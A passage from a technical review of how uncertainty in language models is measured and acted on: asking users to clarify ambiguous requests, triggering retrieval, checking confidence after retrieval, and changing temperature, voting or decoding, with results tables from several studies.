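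This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. With two phrases, the share of the first is

φ₁ = ½ [I(Y; C₁) + I(Y; C₁ | C₂)]

where Y is the answer and C₁ and C₂ are the meanings of the phrases. Suppose each phrase has two equally likely meanings, and the model answers "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution. One combination in four gives "yes", so the entropy is 0.562. Clarifying the man first removes 0.216 on average, and clarifying him after the bank removes 0.347, so his share is 0.281. The bank's share is the same. Together they make 0.562, which is the ambiguity score that clarification ensembling would give for the same combinations.

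The number of combinations grows quickly, so two phrases need 45 answers and three need 135. Some combinations also make little sense, such as a robber at a riverbank, because the model writes the meanings of each phrase separately.

The table gives AUROC for picking out ambiguous inputs.

| Dataset | Answering model | Clarification ensembling | ShaQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | GPT-4 | 0.607 | 0.658 |
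| AmbigQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.646 | 0.636 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.648 |
| AmbiEnt | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.554 | 0.777 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.507 | 0.720 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.765 |

On AmbigQA, ShaQ does only slightly better than a single score for the whole input, and with one model it does worse. On AmbiEnt it does much better, even allowing for a test set of only 150 examples. Some of this gain may come from the first step alone, since an input with no detected phrase automatically scores zero. But ShaQ also does much better on inputs with at least two detected phrases (0.80 against 0.53 with GPT-5.4-mini), so the first step can't explain all of it.

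Neither dataset marks which phrases are ambiguous, so these results don't show whether ShaQ finds the right ones. In a separate test, a language model played the user and rewrote ambiguous AmbigQA questions using each method's output. With ShaQ, the rewrites changed 5.5 words on average and entropy fell by 0.039, about a tenth of its starting value. With semantic entropy, they changed 6.5 words and entropy fell by 0.033, while with clarification ensembling, they changed 6.8 words and entropy rose by 0.063. The averages are consistent with a set of only 33 questions. Like Nan and colleagues' test of clarification by diagnosed cause, this test measured entropy, not whether the new answers were right.

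Lee, Yoon and Lee also ran ShaQ on staged interviews between doctors and patients. In one, it flagged "pretty dark" in a description of phlegm, and the doctor next asked about blood. The published cases are selected examples, so it is unclear how often the method flags harmless phrases.

### Agents that can ask

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, such as finding and buying a product online. Its confidence may be low because the request is vague or because the next step is hard, but asking the user a question helps only when the request is vague. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompts the agent at each step to report one number for its confidence in its next action and another for its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score runs from 0, for a complete request, to 1, for a request missing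 critical details. If the score is 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification.

Matsnev adapted two existing benchmarks by making half of the tasks underspecified. WebShop-Clarification removes details such as colour or material from shopping requests. ALFWorld-Clarification, a text simulation of household chores, leaves either the object or its destination out of the request, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks about an underspecified task, it receives the full original request, so the simulated user always supplies the missing details.

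The comparison covers five models, with 100 tasks per run. Two baselines report only confidence in the action, and one of them also keeps past confidence scores in the agent's history. All three methods let the agent ask for clarification, and the F1 score measures how well its requests match the underspecified tasks.

| Benchmark | Average over five models | One score | One score, kept in history | Two scores |
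|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop-Clarification | F1 for asking | 0.177 | 0.212 | 0.455 |
| WebShop-Clarification | Tasks completed | 10.0% | 7.9% | 10.3% |
| ALFWorld-Clarification | F1 for asking | 0.391 | 0.499 | 0.678 |
| ALFWorld-Clarification | Tasks completed | 41.2% | 41.1% | 37.3% |

The second score makes the agent clearly better than these baselines at deciding when to ask. But an agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 0.667, because half of its requests would be justified and it would miss no task that needed clarification. That F1 is far higher than the two-score method's on WebShop-Clarification and about the same on ALFWorld-Clarification.

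The two-score prompt also urges the agent to be meticulous about anything the request leaves open, while the other prompts only briefly instruct it to seek clarification when the goal is ambiguous. The improvement might come from this stronger encouragement to ask rather than from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Testing a single-score prompt with the same encouragement would help settle this.

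Better decisions about when to ask also didn't lead to more completed tasks. With DeepSeek-v3.2 on ALFWorld-Clarification, the two-score agent asked for clarification on about 93% of the underspecified tasks, but its success rate was 22.9%, compared with 54.0% for the one-score agent. Matsnev suggests that reporting extra uncertainty leaves less reasoning for the task. In runs where only the two-score agent failed, it often reasoned at length about the request and little about its next action.

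### Getting a useful reply

A model that can recognise ambiguity won't necessarily ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often identify ambiguous questions when told to look for them but overwhelmingly answer directly in ordinary use. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that, in a task where a model places pieces by following a person's instructions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too few questions to judge whether they asked at the right moments.

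Telling models to look for ambiguity can make them flag clear requests as ambiguous. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested clear and ambiguous versions of programming requests, and only about half of the requests that models flagged were ambiguous. Flagging every request would do about as well if the two versions were equally common.

When a model asks for clarification, the user may have nothing to add. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) used a simulated user who could not answer every question. When a GPT model could ask only one question, 61.8% of its interactions produced no usable information. This share fell to 37.5% with two questions and 18.9% with three, but each extra question takes more of the user's time.

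Some users could answer clarifying questions but don't volunteer much information. In an example from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a simulated patient asked for a focused plan, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol provided one while some of the patient's medical history was still missing. The paper suggests asking a few targeted questions and briefly explaining why each one matters.

### Does asking improve the final answer?

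Kamiński and colleagues ran the comparison that the medical experiment lacks. They built 423 conversations in which a simulated user reveals the details of a mathematics, programming or writing task one at a time. If a probe indicated that the model still lacked a needed detail, the model asked a question instead of answering. The simulated user then replied with one of the hidden details, word for word.

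Probes trained on single questions mostly failed in these conversations and would have ended the questioning too early in 74% to 98% of them. The medical system may have the same problem, because it uses the same probe to judge whether a user's reply has made the question clear enough. After training on conversations, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.93, only slightly better than the 0.91 of a word-frequency classifier.

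The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed correctly, using the retrained probes.

| Policy | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Ask at random, as often as the probe | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |
| Ask when the probe flags a missing detail | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Ask exactly when a needed detail is missing | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
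| Ask until the user has revealed everything | 0.820 | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.915 |
| Recap the user's messages before answering | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |

Timing matters, since asking at random did worse than ordinary replies for every model. Asking when the probe flagged a missing detail did better than ordinary replies for Granite and Gemma, made no clear difference for Ministral and did worse for Qwen. Asking until the user had revealed everything, the closest policy to always asking, did better than the probe for all four models. A real system couldn't copy that policy exactly, because it depends on knowing how many details the user still has to give.

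Better detection would have added little. Perfect knowledge of when a needed detail was missing raised success by at most 0.08 over the probe, and Qwen still did worse than with ordinary replies. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the main limit is how well models use the clarifications they receive. Restating everything the user had said before the final answer scored higher than the probe for every model, although the difference was statistically clear for only two.

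## Retrieving information when knowledge is missing

Asking the user helps only when the user has the missing information. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) gives the example "Who is the head coach of Forest Green Rovers?" A model's training data may contain little about such an obscure football club, and the user doesn't know the answer either, so the system has to look it up. The answer was Robbie Savage when the paper was written.

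Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. Adaptive retrieval does this only when a signal suggests that the model doesn't know the answer. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) tests a simple version that handles each question in four steps.

1. The model answers from memory, without any passages.
2. The system computes its confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the average is −0.57.
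3. If the confidence is above a threshold, the system returns this answer. The researchers choose the threshold using questions with known answers.
4. Otherwise, the system searches for passages, puts them in the prompt and has the model answer again.

The trigger here is a single score, so a low value could also come from an ambiguous question or one with several right answers.

### When passages help and when they hurt

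Retrieving for every question needs no uncertainty score and never overlooks a gap in the model's knowledge. Adaptive retrieval saves searches, but it can improve accuracy only because retrieved passages sometimes lead a model away from an answer it had right.

Dong and colleagues measured both effects on about 2,000 questions per dataset. They call an answer rescued if it is wrong without passages and right with them, and harmed if the reverse happens. The passages came either from a small pool that is supplied with each question and usually contains the answer, or from a search of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

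| Dataset and model | Passages from | Accuracy, no passages | Accuracy, five passages | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B | Pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3 8B | Pool | 23.7% | 65.9% | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B | Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3 8B | Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
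| TriviaQA, Qwen3 32B | Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3 32B | Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

A perfect trigger would retrieve whenever passages turn a wrong answer into a right one and skip retrieval whenever they do the reverse. Its accuracy would exceed the better of always and never retrieving by the smaller of the rates at which these two changes occur. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, that gain is 3.7 points with the pools and 13.2 points with Wikipedia, so even a perfect trigger can improve only slightly on always retrieving when the search works well.

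For the 32B model on TriviaQA, never retrieving scores 6.6 points higher than always retrieving. A retrieval trigger could therefore beat always retrieving there just by rarely firing, so researchers need to compare it with both policies.

### Is a single score enough?

The broadest comparison, *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025), covers 27 uncertainty scores and 8 purpose-built adaptive retrieval systems, tested on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, and any retrieved passages came from Wikipedia. Questions in the last three datasets in the table require several linked facts. Figures in brackets are the average number of searches per question.

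| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve once | Best uncertainty score | Best purpose-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% (0.81) | 49.6% (0.98) |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% (0.96) | 29.8% (2.14) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% (0.28) | 66.6% (2.06) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% (0.98) | 45.6% (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% (0.99) | 43.8% (3.45) |
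| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% (0.99) | 14.0% (3.63) |

With far fewer searches, single scores match or beat the purpose-built systems on the first three datasets, except for a 0.4-point deficit on TriviaQA. But their lead over always retrieving is mostly tiny. On HotpotQA it is two questions out of 500, and the researchers picked the best of 27 scores separately for each dataset. On four of the six datasets, the trigger fired for at least 96% of questions, which is almost the same as always retrieving. TriviaQA is the exception, because the best score there beat both simple policies while searching for only 28% of questions.

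The purpose-built systems do better on questions that need several facts, but probably not because they recognise gaps in knowledge more accurately. DRAGIN, which searches when it finds uncertain tokens in an answer, had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. But its AUROC for predicting whether the model could answer without retrieval was 0.46 to 0.58 across the six datasets, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for a much simpler score, the average entropy of the answer's tokens. DRAGIN's advantage more likely comes from searching two or three times per question.

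Training a model to state its confidence can produce a better trigger for retrieval. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained this way still used a single score to decide when to retrieve. It answered 41.6% of questions exactly right across five datasets while retrieving for 48.1% of them. This beat always retrieving, and it also beat DRAGIN and a similar system, FLARE, which both retrieved far more often.

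### A stricter baseline

A trigger that retrieves for half the questions should also beat retrieving for a random half. Write D for the change in correctness when the model gets passages: +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues show that the trigger's advantage over random choice is

Cov(R, D)

where R is 1 if the trigger retrieves and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that passages would rescue three of ten answers, harm one and leave six unchanged. Retrieving for a random five gains one right answer on average. A trigger that picks five questions including all three rescues but not the harm gains three, so its advantage is two answers in ten, or 0.2.

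A trigger therefore needs to predict whether a retrieved passage will help, which depends only partly on whether the model lacks the knowledge. A model may lack a fact that the search can't find either.

The next table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the best simple policy. A simple policy uses zero, one or five passages for every question, or chooses randomly between two of these numbers. Both policies had the same limit on the average number of passages, except in the last column, where they had the same expected time, including the time for the first answer from memory.

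| Dataset and model | Passages from | Limit of 0.5 passages | Limit of 2 passages | Limit of 2, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B | Pool | +7.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3 8B | Pool | +5.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B | Wikipedia | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3 8B | Wikipedia | +2.9 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 32B | Wikipedia | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
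| Natural Questions, Qwen3 32B | Wikipedia | +1.2 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

Confidence is useful when few searches are allowed, because it directs them to the questions that need them most. When more searches are allowed, it clearly helps only in settings where retrieved passages often harm answers, and only in some of those. The 32B model's gain on Natural Questions is 3.5 points under lenient grading, but only 0.6 points if answers must match the reference exactly.

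Deciding whether to search takes time because the model has to answer from memory first. For the 8B model on TriviaQA with pools, this first answer takes 107 milliseconds, while retrieving one passage and answering with it takes 146 milliseconds. The trigger saves time only if it skips more than 107/146, or 73%, of the searches.

### Choosing between search and the model's own notes

In *Self-Routing RAG*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model to choose between searching Wikipedia and writing a short passage from memory before it answers. This learned choice replaces the uncertainty score.

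To label each training question, the method ranks ten passages, five retrieved from Wikipedia and five written by the model, by how probable each makes the correct answer. The label is the source with more passages in the top five. At test time, the system multiplies the model's probability of choosing Wikipedia by the share of the 30 most similar training questions for which Wikipedia was better. It searches if the product exceeds a threshold.

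The table compares this policy with always retrieving, using the same fine-tuned models. Each cell shows accuracy with constant retrieval, then accuracy with self-routing, and in brackets the share of questions for which self-routing searched.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Phi-3.5 Mini | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 56.8%, 56.6% (96%) | 56.7%, 56.6% (98%) | 57.3%, 57.2% (99%) |
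| TriviaQA | 66.9%, 66.4% (89%) | 65.9%, 65.7% (92%) | 66.2%, 65.9% (89%) |
| PubHealth (health claims) | 68.9%, 73.0% (40%) | 68.9%, 70.5% (24%) | 59.6%, 68.2% (34%) |
| ARC (school science) | 60.8%, 63.0% (29%) | 82.0%, 85.4% (5%) | 82.1%, 83.0% (46%) |

On the two trivia datasets, self-routing saves few searches and is in every case slightly less accurate than always retrieving. All the improvement comes from health claims and school science, where the model often does better with its own notes.

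The method recognises these kinds of question much better than it chooses a source within one dataset. With Llama 2, its AUROC for identifying questions where retrieval was strictly better averaged only 0.570 over the four datasets. Wu and colleagues report 29% fewer retrievals and 5.1% higher accuracy than the strongest earlier method, but that method is also trained to choose. They don't test a plain confidence threshold, so the results don't show whether learning to choose a source works better than the single scores above.

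### Errors that need something other than a fact

Searching only when a model is uncertain misses confident errors, including ones that a search would easily fix. Gemma always names "The Gangster" as Walter Matthau's first film, so a system that searches when answers disagree would never look it up. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) suggests that such errors could be common on TruthfulQA, a dataset of popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, while five answers that all differed would score 1.61. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58.

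A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested a model that had learned countries' capitals from plain statements. The model gave the right capital 0.2% of the time when a request ended in a colon and 81.4% of the time when it ended in "is". A retrieved passage might fix such an error, but so might rewording the request.

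Faulty reasoning is harder to fix with a retrieved passage than missing knowledge is. Kang and colleagues distinguish contradictions between a model's reasoning steps from false claims about the world. In Nan and colleagues' experiment, the model that got the pH of a mixture wrong still got it wrong after reading the correct procedure. High uncertainty about a calculation would still trigger a search.

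On MuSiQue, where questions need several facts, retrieving once made no real difference, perhaps because the system can't search for the second fact until it has found the first. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) therefore measures uncertainty at each reasoning step. Its score combines three signals, weighted to predict how much a search will help, which is more relevant to deciding when to search than predicting errors. On MuSiQue, the method reached an F1 score of 71.2% with 1.8 searches per question, compared with 65.4% and 3.4 searches for a system that alternates reasoning and searching.

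### Triggering on knowledge uncertainty

A retrieval trigger based on knowledge uncertainty should work better than one based on total uncertainty when questions have several right answers. If a model names a different Beatle each time it is asked for one, its total uncertainty is high, but there is nothing to look up. A trigger based on total uncertainty would search unnecessarily and risk harming a correct answer. The two triggers would probably make similar choices on datasets of clear questions with one answer each.

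Dey and colleagues propose a trigger of this kind. One probe would read the model's internal states to predict how often a fact appears in the training data, and the system would search if the predicted frequency is low. A second probe would predict how evenly the data is split between competing answers, such as the names of Chelsea's several recent head coaches. For questions with competing answers like these, the system would have the model reason for longer instead of searching. This seems risky for facts that change, because reasoning can't reveal a coach appointed after training ended.

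Their only results come from triggering retrieval with a single uncertainty score. On Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B, using semantic entropy to decide when to retrieve raised accuracy by 3.3% over always retrieving and 5.9% over never retrieving. This supports adaptive retrieval but doesn't test the proposed split of uncertainty.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does use a knowledge component to trigger retrieval. Its agent handles simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Before each step, a model proposes five interpretations of what the customer wants and estimates a distribution over the agent's next action under each. The knowledge component is the average entropy of these distributions, as in clarification ensembling. If it exceeds 0.20 and the customer's goal is clear enough, the agent checks its records or the company's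 rules.

With customer questions disabled, this trigger raised success on the 50 airline tasks from 18.0% to 30.0%, but success on the 115 retail tasks fell slightly, from 16.8% to 15.7%. Li and colleagues do not compare it with a trigger that uses total entropy. Such a trigger might do just as well, since by their count 89.1% of 19,022 steps in these tasks concerned information in the company's systems and 10.9% concerned the customer's wishes.

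The knowledge component can also be high when no information is missing. If an agent could equally well look up the reservation or the available flights first, its next action has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), well above the threshold.

Neither paper shows that knowledge uncertainty is a better trigger than total uncertainty. In ordinary question answering, the evidence for uncertainty triggers comes from those based on total uncertainty, confidence in a single answer or predictions of error. A direct test would mix single-answer questions with questions that have several right answers, give both triggers the same number of searches and compare the final accuracy.

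### Confidence after retrieval

The same uncertainty score may detect errors less well once a passage is in the prompt. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how uncertainty should change when the passage is added, assuming the passage is accurate. Its examples use the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?", whose answer is Old Trafford.

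| Axiom | Answer before | Answer after | The passage | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Supports the answer | Fall |
| 2 | Wembley | Wembley | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
| 3 | Wembley | Old Trafford | Supports the new answer | Fall |
| 4 | Old Trafford | Wembley | Contradicts the new answer | Rise |
| 5 | Either | The same | Is irrelevant | Stay about the same |

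They tested seven scores, including semantic entropy, with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on three question datasets. The scores generally satisfied axioms 1 and 3, which require uncertainty to fall, but mostly broke axioms 2 and 4, because uncertainty fell in those cases too. For Llama on PopQA, semantic entropy dropped from 4.19 to 3.41 on average when retrieval replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This version of semantic entropy doesn't rescale the group probabilities, so it can exceed log 10. No score satisfied axiom 5 on every dataset and model.

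The evidence on axiom 2 is weaker than it looks. The main test counted any case where the model gave the same wrong answer before and after retrieval, without checking that the passage contradicted that answer. When the researchers used passages known to be relevant, the fall in semantic entropy was no longer statistically significant. However, they got similar results overall when an entailment model checked each passage.

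Even irrelevant passages reduced average uncertainty on PopQA. Llama's semantic entropy fell from 4.86 to 4.37 overall. It rose from 3.90 to 4.32 on questions where the answer stayed the same, so the overall fall must come from questions where the answer changed. On those questions, an irrelevant passage seems to have moved the model to a new answer that it then gave more consistently.

Repeated sampling can't expose this problem, because every sample uses the same passage. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives an example about the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The question was which pharaoh the temple in front of it honours. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search found material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby. All five sampled answers were "Ramesses II", so their entropy was zero.

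Julka found that all five samples agreed in 59% of errors with ordinary passage search, and in 42% with a system that searches a network of linked facts. These percentages are upper bounds on errors caused by bad retrieval, since a model can also repeat its own false belief. Whatever the cause, a second check for disagreement wouldn't trigger another search in these cases.

Low uncertainty is also weak evidence that an agent has found the information it needs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, total entropy fell from 0.58 to 0.11 over the first 16 steps, but the full system completed only 28.2% of tasks.

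A better check is whether the passage supports the answer. Soudani and colleagues multiply the uncertainty score by 1.20 − α, where

α = 0.05 E + 0.05 R₁ + 0.90 R₂

E measures whether the answers before and after retrieval agree, and R₁ and R₂ measure how well the passage supports each answer. All three range from 0 to 1. If the answer stays the same and the passage fully supports it, the uncertainty is multiplied by 0.20. If the passage doesn't support it at all, the multiplier is 1.15.

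With a small fact-checking model supplying R₁ and R₂, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. But it can't catch the Osireion error, because the entropy there was zero and the correction only multiplies it. Julka's separate check, which compares the retrieved passages with the answer, did flag that error. The correction also cuts the uncertainty by 80% when a passage states a falsehood that matches the model's original answer.

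## Changing the sampling when answers vary from draw to draw

Changing the sampling affects only which answer is drawn from the model's existing distribution, whereas clarifying a question or retrieving a passage gives the model new information. This can be enough when the right answer is the most likely one but a random draw returns another, as when Gemma sometimes wrongly named Ted Cassidy as the voice of Gomez. The operator can lower the temperature, switch to greedy decoding, or sample several answers and return the most common one.

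### When a lower temperature helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each one token long. If the right answer has probability 0.6, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, and greedy decoding always gives it. If the right answer has probability 0.4, the same changes lower it to 0.31 and then to zero. The table also shows majority votes over answers drawn at temperature 1.

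| Method | Chance of a right answer, starting at 0.6 | Chance of a right answer, starting at 0.4 | Entropy of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 |
| One draw, temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.617 |
| Vote over 5 draws | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.625 |
| Vote over 25 draws | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.429 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both questions have the same entropy in every row. Halving the temperature lowers it from 0.673 to 0.617 nats whether the change helps or hurts, so lower uncertainty is not evidence that the fix worked.

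Lower temperatures are most clearly useful for long answers. Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer at temperature 1 and has a 1% chance at each token of a slip that ruins the answer. About 87% of such answers will contain a slip. At temperature 0.5, the chance per token falls to about 0.01%, and only about 2% of answers contain one. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of accuracy in mathematics at high temperatures to wrong tokens at a few sensitive positions.

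An operator can use greedy decoding without first diagnosing decoding uncertainty. Suppose a model's draws split 60/40 between two answers on many questions, and the likelier answer is right on 70% of those questions and the other answer on the rest. Greedy decoding then gets 70% right, compared with 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% for single draws. Greedy decoding does better whenever the likelier answer is right more than half the time, and it changes almost nothing on questions where the draws already agree. The simple policy for questions with one short answer is therefore to use greedy decoding every time. A diagnosis would help only if it identified the questions where the likelier answer is wrong.

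### What the variation may be a symptom of

Suppose a model answers "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" with Scarlett Johansson 60% of the time and Sterling Holloway 40%. If the model knows who voiced the snake in each film, the variation comes from the ambiguous question. Greedy decoding would always name Johansson, even for users who mean the 1967 film, and would hide the variation that might have prompted a clarifying question. If the model doesn't know, greedy decoding only makes it repeat the same guess.

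In both cases, the split existed before any answer was drawn, so high decoding uncertainty is often a symptom of ambiguity or missing knowledge. Changing the sampling is the right fix only when the most likely answer is correct, and the amount of variation doesn't indicate whether it is.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the success rate on individual questions depends on temperature. They tested four open-weight models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For almost every question, either greedy decoding was always right and the success rate fell as the temperature rose, or greedy decoding was always wrong and the success rate rose to a peak before falling.

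Some questions in the second group had their peak just above zero, and the models usually solved them once there was a little randomness. This can happen because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely answer. For example, a model asked who wrote "Octopus's Garden" might begin with "George" 40% of the time, "Ringo" 35% and "It was Ringo" 25%. Greedy decoding would name George Harrison, even though 60% of draws would name Ringo Starr.

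Average accuracy can hide these opposite effects. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 31.4% accuracy on mathematics problems at temperature 0, 32.1% at 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at 1. With 156 answers at each temperature, the highest and lowest results differ by only four correct answers.

### Majority voting has the same limit

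Voting would fix the Octopus's Garden error, because it counts whole answers. On GSM8K, voting over 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The right answer doesn't need a majority if the wrong ones are scattered. If the right answer has a probability of 30%, it will usually win a large vote against seven wrong answers at 10% each, but lose to one wrong answer at 40%. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" because it converges on the most likely answer, right or wrong.

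*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single answers with votes over 64 answers on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions. For Llama 3 8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while the chance fell on 65.7%. The averages rose because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses.

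Bahuguna also tested whether agreement among answers could be used to decide when to vote. The system drew eight answers, accepted the most common one if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 answers. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting over 64, while using 63% and 71% as many samples. Checking agreement therefore saved computation but didn't identify the questions where voting did harm.

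Voting also fails when the model never produces the right answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open-weight reasoning models. A vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time.

They then drew eight more answers and replaced the original vote if enough of them agreed on something else. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the result. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. Running a program provides a calculation that sampling more text doesn't. Requiring at least six of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

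Reasoning before answering may make the remaining errors harder to outvote, because wrong answers match each other more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. For the 8B model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 0.379 without reasoning to 0.509 with it. It rose in all ten comparisons of model and dataset. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems with fewer than half the answers right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

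### Measuring and answering need different settings

Greedy decoding is often a good way to answer, but it hides the variation that a detector needs. Sampling at a low temperature hides some of it too. If a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, ten draws all agree 35% of the time. At temperature 0.5, they all agree 88% of the time. When all ten agree, the estimated semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling at temperature 1 to compute the score and at 0.1 to generate the answer being tested.

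*Generating with Confidence* (2023) also predicted that its sampling-based measures would fail at very low temperatures. The best temperature for measurement is less clear. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) warns that high temperatures add noise unrelated to the model's uncertainty. It tests a different signal, whether entropy falls at every step of a model's reasoning. Accuracy was higher on problems where it did than on the others, by 23.1 points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1. With 300 problems, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the test doesn't identify a best temperature.

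### Decoding strategies and token probabilities

Scores based on token probabilities can work with greedy decoding, because the model computes the probabilities before the decoder picks a token. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested how such scores change under nine deterministic decoding strategies when models answer trivia questions, summarise news, translate German and write programs.

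The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, multiplied by 100, for a score based on the probability of the whole answer. Contrastive search reduces repetition by penalising tokens whose internal representations resemble those of earlier tokens. DoLa aims to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last.

| Decoding strategy | Llama 3 8B, all tasks | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Zephyr 7B, all tasks | Zephyr 7B, TriviaQA |
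|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.60 | 20.80 | 30.45 | 64.85 |
| Contrastive search | 24.01 | 16.89 | 31.43 | 65.22 |
| DoLa | 19.67 | 20.11 | 30.79 | 63.90 |
| Beam search | 13.96 | 22.88 | 26.53 | 53.29 |
| Diverse beam search | 12.81 | −9.70 | 23.89 | 64.19 |

Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that contrastive search gives the best uncertainty estimates on average. In the table, it leads greedy decoding by at most one point, and it does worse on TriviaQA with Llama 3. They also tuned the setting for contrastive search for each task and quality measure, while greedy decoding has nothing to tune. The table gives a stronger reason to avoid some strategies than to prefer contrastive search.

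Changing the decoding method can lower uncertainty without improving answers much. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, DoLa cut the average token entropy from 0.80 to 0.41, but the average Rouge-L score rose only from 5.75 to 5.86 out of 100. Entropy also became slightly worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

A smaller test with Llama 2 7B included random sampling. Across trivia, translation and programming, the average ratio was 31.24 for greedy decoding and 30.76 for temperature sampling. But these scores come from a single answer, and the study did not systematically test semantic entropy.

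### Searching at uncertain tokens

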